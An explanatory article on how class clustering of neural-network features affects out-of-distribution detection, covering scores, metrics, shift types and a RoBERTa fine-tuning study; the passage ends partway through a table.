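# How clustering of training features by class label affects the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

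## What out-of-distribution detection is and how class clustering is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained model in use receives an input from outside its training distribution. It matters most for classifiers, because they return one of a fixed list of labels whatever the input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Researchers still usually test detection as Hendrycks and Gimpel did, by training a classifier on one dataset, feeding it inputs from another, and checking whether a number computed from the network separates the two datasets.

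Many detectors compute that number from the network's internal features. Training on labels gathers the features of each class into a cluster. Experiments have given mixed results on whether tight clusters with wide gaps between them make out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect. One would expect them to, because the gaps should leave plenty of empty space in which an unfamiliar input stands out.

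### A score and a threshold

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) studies a classifier that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The classifier has labels for 26 conditions, including acne, psoriasis, eczema and melanoma, but not for many rarer ones, such as granuloma annulare, a ring-shaped rash. Given a photograph of this rash, it can only divide its probability among the 26 labels, and it may assign most of that probability to tinea, which also forms rings. A doctor would much rather have the program flag the case for human review.

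A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, so a small lead for one class becomes a large one.

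An OOD detector therefore adds a separate decision. It computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, and flags it as OOD otherwise. ID data come from the same distribution and classes as the training data. Because OOD inputs aren't known in advance, practitioners usually set the threshold $\lambda$ on ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high share of them, typically 95%.

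### Features, and why labels pull them together

A deep classifier has many layers that turn the input into a vector $f(x)$, often of several hundred numbers, and a last layer that reads the classes off that vector. The numbers in $f(x)$ are the features. For each class $c$ the last layer computes a logit, $\ell_c(x) = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)}}$$

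Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct label $y$, averaged over the training set. The last layer can only compute weighted sums of the features. So for the "dog" logit to be the highest on every picture of a dog, the earlier layers have to map all those pictures to roughly the same region, away from the regions of the other classes.

Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, make this precise. They prove that cross-entropy is an upper bound on a loss defined over pairs of inputs. One part of that loss falls as inputs of the same class move closer together, and the other falls as different classes move apart. Pushing cross-entropy down therefore tends to do both, although pairs appear nowhere in its formula. They also put the point in terms of information. Minimising cross-entropy maximises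 the mutual information between the features $Z$ and the labels $Y$,

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The features should spread widely overall, and little once the label is fixed. Tightness by itself would have a useless solution, with every input at a single point, and the other term rules that out. Carried on long enough, training can approach neural collapse, where each class shrinks towards one point and the class means spread evenly.

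The loss covers only inputs that have one of the training labels. Where the network sends a picture of something else is a by-product.

### Four scores

Two common scores use only the logits. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The 91% on noise does not make it worthless, since digits may still score higher than noise does, and a detector needs only the ranking. But MSP depends on differences between logits and ignores their overall size. With two classes, the logits (4, 0) and (9, 5) both give 0.98. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

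$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}$$

With the full formula's temperature parameter set to 1, the two pairs of logits now score 4.02 and 9.02. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a classifier of everyday objects had a softmax confidence of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. *TriScore* (2026) still uses this form of score but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes get large logits whatever the input.

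Other scores go back to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud around its own mean $\mu_c$, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. With $N$ training inputs, $N_c$ of them in class $c$,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

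$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, in squared form and with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score high. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite it in a way that is easier to picture. Along each principal direction of $\Sigma$, take the squared displacement from the class mean, divide it by the variance in that direction, and add up the results. A displacement of 2 contributes 1 where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25. Note that $\Sigma$ holds the spread within classes. If training squeezes the clusters along some direction, a given displacement along it counts for more. (A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data.)

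The Gaussian assumption is a strong one. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested it on their own features and rejected it. Their alternative assumes no shape at all. They rescale every feature vector to length one, $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x) \rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training input $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

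Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a dataset of ten classes and $k = 200$ for one of a hundred. This formula does not use class labels, which matter only through the training that shaped the features. Sun and colleagues found that the method needs a compact, length-normalised feature space to work well.

### AUROC and FPR95

Studies mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

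Suppose a detector scores twenty ID inputs: eighteen get 0.9, one gets 0.4 and one gets 0.2. Five OOD inputs get 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The ID input scores higher in 93 of the 100 ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 0.93. To accept nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, the threshold has to drop to 0.4, which also lets through three of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 60%. If the ID input at 0.4 scored 0.8 instead, AUROC would rise only to 0.96, but FPR95 would fall to zero. A few low-scoring ID inputs can therefore change FPR95 a lot while barely changing AUROC.

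FPR95 can also change much more than AUROC in full-scale experiments. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP over six OOD datasets, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Switching from MSP to energy lowered average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Averages over datasets can also hide which score does better on each one. Sun and colleagues tested two of the feature-based scores on a single CIFAR-10 network. The Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbours on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but a much higher one on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

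FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, treats ID inputs as positive, which gives FPR95 the meaning above. The next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the first toy example, FPR95 is 60% under the first definition and 10% under the second. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, so it is easier to compare between papers.

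### Compactness, dispersion and separability

To say whether clustering helps detection, one has to measure the clustering. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, supply the measures that several later studies use. Features and class means are first rescaled to length one, so that the product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. With $C$ classes,

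$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i^\top \mu_c, \qquad \text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mu_c^\top \mu_{c'}$$

Compactness is the average cosine between an input and its own class mean, and dispersion is the average cosine between two class means. Ming and colleagues convert both to degrees, so a smaller compactness angle means tighter classes and a larger dispersion angle means classes further apart. For a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, they found a compactness of 24.5° and a dispersion of 67.2°. The classes could have been further apart, since ten class means spread as evenly as possible would be about 96° apart.

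ID-OOD separability brings in the strange inputs. Writing $\theta$ for the angle between two vectors, it is

$$\text{Separability} = \underset{x \,\in\, \text{OOD}}{\text{mean}} \, \min_c \theta(z_x, \mu_c) \; - \; \underset{x \,\in\, \text{ID}}{\text{mean}} \, \min_c \theta(z_x, \mu_c)$$

or, in words, how much further OOD inputs lie from their nearest class mean than ID inputs do. (The formula as Ming and colleagues print it uses cosines, where the same gap comes out negative; their reported values are in degrees and positive.) The cross-entropy network managed 12.0° on average over five OOD datasets.

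Compactness means little unless it is compared with dispersion. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured both for the language model RoBERTa on 20NewsGroups, a collection of posts on twenty topics. One round of training on the topic labels raised compactness from 4.3° to 19.6°, so each class became more spread out, but it also raised dispersion from 1.5° to 91.0°, so the classes moved much farther apart. Before this training, a typical post was almost three times as far from its own class mean as two class means were from each other, and the twenty classes overlapped within a narrow range of directions. Afterwards, the classes were better clustered, because the spread within a class was only about a fifth of the distance between classes.

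Small angles of this kind can arise simply because all the feature vectors share a large common component, which makes them point in nearly the same direction and brings the cosines between them close to 1. The Mahalanobis distance does not shrink with the angles, because it subtracts a mean and rescales each direction, so it can capture differences that look negligible in degrees. Separability therefore describes the geometry of the features but only imperfectly predicts how well a particular detector will perform.

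### New classes, new sources, near and far

OOD inputs can differ from the training data in class, source or style. In a same-domain shift, they belong to new classes but come from the same source as the training data. Uppaal and colleagues create one by training on some categories in a collection of news items and holding out the others. In a domain shift, the source or style is different, whether or not the classes change. In Uppaal and colleagues' example with unchanged classes, a model that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative is given inputs from SST-2, another sentiment dataset with the same two labels.

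Related terms draw slightly different distinctions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that does not affect the relation between input and label. Work on text often calls the latter "background shift". Both shifts can occur at once, in which case *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) classifies by the more prominent one.

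Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how closely they resemble the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) consider a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of animals, plants and objects. House numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD for this classifier, and earlier methods detected them with an AUROC of about 99%. Pictures from CIFAR-10 are near-OOD, and the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. When Fort and colleagues tried the near-OOD task by eye, their AUROC was about 96%.

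| Training data | New inputs | New classes? | New source or style? | Common description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some news categories | Other categories, same collection | Yes | No | Same-domain shift |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Yes | Hardly | Near-OOD |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | Yes | Yes | Far-OOD |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 | No | Yes | Domain shift |

Some benchmarks equate near-OOD with same-domain shift and far-OOD with domain shift, but others use different criteria. *MultiOOD* (2024) defines near-OOD as held-out classes of the same dataset, and far-OOD as new classes together with a change of domain. Zhang and colleagues group datasets by image content when the training data are CIFAR. For ImageNet, with its thousand classes, they found content too ambiguous and grouped datasets by how difficult each one is for existing detectors. The same dataset can therefore get different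 labels. With ImageNet as training data, OpenImage-O is far-OOD for Zhang and colleagues but near-OOD in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024). A change of source can also be slight, as between two sets of film reviews, and it would be odd to call that shift "far".

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the kind of input in the last row of the table. Uppaal and colleagues want SST-2 flagged, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to reject a blurred photograph of a dog, because it still shows a dog. A network whose features ignore blur, style and source would do well by Zhang and colleagues' standard but badly by that of Uppaal and colleagues.

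## Why shared features say little when the new classes resemble the old ones

If new inputs come from the same source as the training data, a network that ignores style and source can detect them almost as well as one that doesn't. Suppose a classifier sorts a newspaper's articles into politics, sport and business, and someone gives it an article from the same paper's food section. House style, typical length and date format are the same in all four sections, so a detector that measured only those could not tell that the food article was new. Vocabulary does differ, and the classifier also needs vocabulary to tell politics from sport. This overlap between the features that separate the training classes and those that reveal a new one is the main reason to expect clustering by class label to help.

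1. OOD inputs often come in classes of their own. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers take "out-of-distribution" to mean just this.
2. In a same-domain shift, the new classes have nearly the same overall distribution as the training classes, since both come from one source.
3. Shared features have the same distribution in every training class, and so presumably in the new classes too.
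4. A score computed from shared features alone then takes the same values, equally often, on ID and OOD inputs. Its AUROC is 0.5.
5. Only class-specific features can separate the two. Training on labels makes those features prominent, so it should make such inputs easier to detect.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3 that unseen classes will share the features that the training classes share, which is a guess. If twenty news categories have the same distribution of article lengths, a twenty-first probably does too, but a category of one-line corrections would not. Step 5 also leaves out combinations of features, since a new class could have ordinary lengths and ordinary vocabulary but pair them in an unusual way.

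Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They held out some classes from each of eight image datasets, each of a single kind (tissue slides, satellite images, food photographs and so on), and computed Mahalanobis distances from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels. The average AUROC was 0.996 for images from other domains but only 0.62 for the held-out classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the low figure to a lack of any class-discriminative structure in such features. That seems slightly too strong, because 0.62 is still better than guessing. Either the features contain some class information or the held-out classes differ a little in what the other classes share.

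### Where the split comes from

The distinction goes back to *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), in which Ren, Liu and colleagues tried to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never seen. They counted an input as OOD only if its class was new. They trained a generative model, which estimates how probable an input is, on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten known classes. Fragments from sixty classes discovered after 2016 should then have looked improbable to the model, but they hardly did, and the AUROC was 0.63.

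The culprit was GC-content, the percentage of letters in a fragment that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, related groups tend to have similar values, and the model's probabilities followed it closely. A fragment from an unknown bacterium could get a high probability merely for having the right GC-content. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each input as a background part $x_B$, governed by general statistics of this kind, and a semantic part $x_S$, which holds patterns specific to the training data. Assuming that the two are independent,

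$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

In practice nobody knows which letters belong to which part. So they trained a second model on copies of the data in which they had replaced letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This damages the patterns but largely preserves the background statistics. Writing $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta_0$ for the background model, the score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S),$$

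because the background terms roughly cancel if both models have learned them equally well. AUROC on the bacteria rose from 0.63 to 0.76. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and tested on handwritten digits, it rose from 0.09 to 0.99.

If the backgrounds had been alike, they could only have diluted the signal and pulled AUROC towards 0.5, so a value as low as 0.09 means that they differed a great deal. Digit images contain many empty pixels, which are easy to predict, so the model assigned the digits a higher probability than the clothes it had trained on. The bacteria therefore illustrate the five-step argument much better than the digits, whose backgrounds carried a strong signal that pushed the score in the wrong direction.

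Cancelling the background also requires some prior knowledge. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, objects that one must first discover the background statistics and train a model of them. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets the background model as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of OOD inputs. Under this interpretation, the method works to the extent that the stand-in resembles real OOD inputs.

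Labels play no part in this version of the split. Ren and colleagues divided up inputs, and "semantic" meant typical of the training data as a whole. The version based on labels comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, which divides any representation $\phi(x)$ of an input into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$, independent of each other, such that for every label $y$

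$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s).$$

Uppaal and colleagues apply the same definition to the features inside a language model, where background features are shared across classes and semantic features are class-specific.

With this definition one can see which detectors are able to use which features. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y),$$

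since the background factor is the same for every class and drops out. The confidence of an ideal classifier therefore ignores shared features entirely, while the probability of the input, $p(x)$, depends on both kinds. Choosing a score amounts to a bet on the kind of shift. In the same paper's tests on text, a classifier's confidence did better than a language model's probabilities on new news categories (AUROC 0.79 against 0.60) and much worse when film reviews came from a different dataset (0.66 against 0.98).

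### An example with two coordinates

The paper also includes a simulation of the two kinds of shift, using two Gaussian clusters in 200 dimensions. The main effects also appear in two dimensions, where they can be worked out by hand.

Let each input have a class coordinate $s$ and a shared coordinate $b$, independent of each other. Two ID classes of equal size have average $s$ values of $-3$ and $+3$. In both classes, $b$ averages 0 and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A new class has $s$ centred on 0 and the same distribution of $b$ as the ID classes. Any score based on $b$ alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

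The coordinate $s$ does separate the new class from the old ones, but a detector can easily misuse it. Suppose the detector ignores the labels and fits a single Gaussian to all the ID values of $s$. The fitted mean is 0 and the variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The new class sits right at the fitted mean, in a gap that contains hardly any training data, so it looks more typical than the training data do. With $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, the AUROC is

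$$P(|s_{\text{new}}| > |s_{\text{ID}}|) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt 2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{3}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.03.$$

Now let the detector use the labels and measure the distance in $s$ to the nearest class mean. To accept 95% of ID inputs, it has to accept everything within 1.96 of $-3$ or $+3$. A new input therefore passes if it strays more than $3 - 1.96 = 1.04$ from 0:

$$\text{FPR95} \approx 2\,(1 - \Phi(1.04)) \approx 30\%.$$

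AUROC is 0.93. So the same coordinate gives a nearly useless detector or a fairly good one, depending on whether the detector knows that there are two clusters. (The detectors that cancel shared directions by subtraction also combine class-wise and pooled distances.)

Adding $b$ to the distance turns the accepted region into a disc of radius 2.45 around each mean and raises FPR95 from 30% to about 46%. The threshold has to be wider to allow for ordinary variation in $b$, which doesn't help detect the new classes. With hundreds of shared directions instead of one, the increase in FPR95 could be much larger.

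Tighter clusters help a lot here. If training halves every spread in $s$, the detector accepts only inputs within 0.98 of a class mean. To be accepted, an input from the new class would have to lie at least 2.02 from 0, which is more than four standard deviations for that class, so FPR95 falls to about 0.005%. This assumes that the new class's spread also halves, even though the training loss did not include that class. If the new class keeps its spread of 1, FPR95 is about 4%, still far below 30%.

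The position of the new class matters even more. Suppose training maps it onto $s = +3$, with the same spread as the class already there. Then 95% of the new inputs pass, and this would still be true if the clusters were ten times tighter. The maximum softmax probability can also miss a new class that lies far from the training classes. In this example an ideal classifier's confidence grows with $|s|$, so the score detects a new class at 0 very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but a new class at $s = 8$ would get almost complete confidence, although it lies five standard deviations from the nearest class mean.

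In a domain shift, the OOD inputs might have the same $s$ as the class at $+3$ but a $b$ that averages 6. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest class mean in both coordinates accepts only about one in ten thousand of them. If training has removed $b$ from the features, the OOD inputs are indistinguishable from that class, and any detector accepts 95% of them. If training only shrinks $b$ to a tenth of its size, a detector that uses plain distance to the nearest class mean still accepts about 94%, but one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction, works as well as it did before $b$ shrank.

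### Where the argument fails

Clustering does better in this example because $b$ has the same distribution in the new class as in the old ones and $s$ places the new class away from both means. Real data may violate either condition, and we cannot tell from the training data alone whether both hold.

OOD inputs often differ from the training data in shared features as well. *WDiscOOD*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, splits the features of ImageNet models into a subspace where the training classes separate most clearly and a residual subspace where they overlap. It measures an input's distance to the nearest class mean in the first subspace and to the mean of all the training data in the second. The residual distance beat other subspace methods and even some scores based on the classifier's output. The OOD datasets included Places, iNaturalist and Textures, which have new classes but also come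 from other sources. The result is therefore a good reason to keep shared features when the source may change, but it is little evidence that they help detect new classes from the same source.

The feature directions that help detection depend on the OOD data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together, which no real detector could do, and kept the number of components that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average over four ImageNet models. But the components that helped with one OOD dataset hurt detection on others. For a small vision transformer, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new object classes, made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse.

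The other condition fails when class-specific features do not separate the new class from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. Features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck need not distinguish it from a dog, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. This is the case in which training maps the new class onto $s = +3$, and gathering the cats into a tighter cluster would not by itself have moved the dogs out of it.

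A class-specific feature may also only happen to correlate with the label in the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* considers classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs that share many words usually have the label "follows", so word overlap is a class-specific feature by definition. The HANS dataset consists of pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow, so the feature has a value familiar from training but indicates the wrong label. The classifier's confidence hardly distinguished these pairs from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.55), whereas a language model detected their unusual templates almost perfectly (0.98).

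It is harder to say how much of the failure on realistic data comes from features that overlap completely. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features to approximate the best possible detector. It still misclassified many inputs from the harder datasets, and they call this remaining error irreducible. But some of the error may come from the classifier rather than the features, because a linear classifier can only divide the space in two with a flat boundary. In the two-coordinate example, it would get an AUROC of 0.5 on a new class halfway between the old ones, while distance to the nearest mean gets 0.93.

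### New classes that a classifier cannot reveal

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, work out for an idealised case which new classes are undetectable in principle. They model each training class as a round Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_i$, and define the semantic space as everything one can reach by combining differences between class means:

$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \mu_2 - \mu_3,\; \ldots,\; \mu_{C-1} - \mu_C\}.$$

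With $C$ classes, $S$ has at most $C - 1$ dimensions. They call the remaining directions the covariate space. All class means have the same component there, and because every cloud has the same shape, these directions are shared features in the full sense. (In real features, two classes can have the same mean along a direction but different spreads, and the definition would miss that difference.)

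Long and colleagues then show, under some simplifying assumptions, that a linear classifier trained on such data ends up with zero weight on the covariate space. Those directions carry no information about the label, so minimizing the loss does not sustain any weight on them, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. So if a new class has the same mean as a training class within $S$, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, and no score computed from those outputs can separate the classes, however far apart they are in other directions. In the two-coordinate example, $S$ is the $s$ axis, so the inputs with $b$ around 6 cannot be detected from the classifier's output.

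A simulation with four classes and four coordinates agreed closely. The trained weights had magnitudes of about 1.19 on the two semantic coordinates and at most 0.003 on the other two. Three output-based scores had AUROCs of about 0.51 when the new class matched a training class in $S$, wherever it lay in the covariate space. When the new class lay halfway between two training classes in $S$, the AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.80.

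Under this definition, whether a new class counts as a semantic shift depends on the training labels. Long and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, which has more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes. They trained one network on 100 breeds, each with its own label. For another network, they merged the same 100 breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well each network could tell the 100 familiar breeds from 26 new ones.

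| Score | AUROC, breeds labelled separately | AUROC, breeds merged |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Energy | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 0.50 |

With the breeds merged under one label, none of the ten detectors scored above 0.53 on new breeds. The same network could still detect new classes of other objects, where most detectors reached about 0.8. During training, detection of new breeds improved along with classification accuracy in the network with separate labels, but stayed at chance in the network with merged labels.

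Nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance use the features rather than the classifier's output, so the theorem allows them to succeed if the features still contain information about the breed. Both failed in the experiment. Training may have removed this information, and related work, including *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), offers proofs that training on labels can discard shared features. But both methods could also fail when the information remains, because 100 breeds spread over one "dog" cluster may leave no gap where a new breed would stand out. Long and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found the merged breeds jumbled together, which fits the first explanation better, though such plots can hide structure. A more direct test would be to freeze the network trained on the merged breeds and train a new last layer on its features to identify the breed.

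## A text classifier before and after fine-tuning

Most text classifiers begin as general-purpose language models that have already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. A developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on labelled examples. The same detector can run on the network before fine-tuning, when class labels have not yet shaped its features, and afterwards, when the features cluster by class. Uppaal and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with RoBERTa, a model of about 125 million parameters that learned by filling in words missing from text. Fine-tuning made it much easier to detect news from unfamiliar categories, but harder to detect text from other sources.

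### Nine pairs of datasets

In seven of the nine tests, the ID data are posts from 20NewsGroups and the OOD inputs are film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), passages for testing logical inference (RTE and MNLI), image captions (Multi30K), news items (NewsCategory) or requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150). The eighth tests the domain shift, with IMDB reviews as ID data and SST-2 reviews as OOD inputs. The ninth tests the same-domain shift, between categories of NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost items. Uppaal and colleagues kept near-duplicate categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group, because otherwise some of the new classes would not have been new.

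They fine-tuned RoBERTa in three ways, for ten epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data). One was plain cross-entropy. Another, task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), spends three epochs filling in missing words in the ID texts before moving on to cross-entropy. The last adds a supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) to the cross-entropy. For a text $i$ whose features $z_i$ have length one, this loss is

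$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the texts with the same label as $i$, $A(i)$ contains all the texts compared with it, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when texts with the same label move together and other texts move away, so it rewards class clustering directly.

The detectors were the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest neighbour. On the pre-trained model, labels inform the Mahalanobis score but not the features. The FPR95 of this score on five of the nine pairs was as follows:

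| ID data | OOD data | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | TAPT | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20NewsGroups | RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20NewsGroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| NewsCategory, some classes | NewsCategory, other classes | 93.9% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

On the four pairs that the table leaves out, FPR95 was zero before fine-tuning and between 15% and 25% after it.

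For the new news categories, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.550 to 0.877 and that of nearest neighbours from 0.816 to 0.925. The Mahalanobis score gained three times as much because it started barely better than guessing. It probably did so poorly before fine-tuning because the class means of the pre-trained features almost coincide. The score is then roughly the distance from a single centre, and the new categories lie around the same centre. Nearest neighbours can still detect small local groups of texts on the same topic.

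The cross-entropy and SupCon rows for NewsCategory are identical in all eight figures, probably because of a copying error. The error hardly matters, since a separate epoch-by-epoch table lists a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.887 for cross-entropy rather than 0.877. Uppaal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, except on two pairs, for which they report averages over three runs. Those averages match the single-run results to three decimal places in every cell, which is unlikely if the training runs were independent. The study therefore gives little idea of how much the results vary from run to run.

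### From one cluster to many

Uppaal and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Pre-trained RoBERTa puts all the texts from one source in one cluster, whatever their class, and texts from another source in a different cluster. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class. The fine-tuned network also maps OOD texts towards the classes they most resemble, but these texts match the classes imperfectly, so they end up in the space between the class clusters. They are then closer to the ID data than they were when each source had its own region.

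Earlier work had found clusters of this kind. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, EU legislation, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged a model's features over the words of each sentence, fitted five Gaussian clusters without using the source labels, and named each cluster after its most common source. With features from BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, 88% of sentences fell in a cluster named after their source. The figure was 79% with RoBERTa's features and 54% with those from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

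These clusters reflect topic as well as style. A subtitle that mentions a virus could fall in the medical cluster, and one about a high priest in the Koran cluster. This may be why the nearest-neighbour method had some success detecting inputs from unseen news categories even before fine-tuning.

The angles fit the first half of the explanation. On 20NewsGroups, one epoch of cross-entropy training separated twenty overlapping classes into clusters and increased the angle between class means from 1.5° to 91°. For the split news categories, one epoch raised ID-OOD separability from 0.1° to 12.2°.

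The second half of the explanation seems incomplete to the extent that it relies on foreign texts landing between clusters. A detector that measures distance to the nearest class should catch a text halfway between two tight clusters, as in the two-coordinate example. Most RTE texts are still detectable after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.945. The detector's mistakes must come mainly from texts that land in or near a class cluster.

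The pair of film-review datasets shows this most clearly. Since the two datasets share their labels, a good sentiment classifier should map both to the same two clusters. After one epoch with SupCon, the two class means were 136° apart, and a typical review was 19° from its own mean. After ten epochs, the means were 168° apart, almost opposite, and the spread had shrunk to 4°. Yet detection got worse over those nine epochs, with FPR95 rising from 38% to 80%. This matches the domain shift in the two-coordinate example, where training had removed the shared feature that set the new inputs apart.

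### More epochs and the case for stopping early

Uppaal and colleagues measured accuracy, angles and detection after every epoch. The table gives their results for cross-entropy, with the values after the first and the tenth epoch in each cell. (Their epoch-by-epoch angles for 20NewsGroups differ slightly from those above.)

| | 20NewsGroups and RTE | IMDB and SST-2 | NewsCategory, split by class |
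|---|---|---|---|
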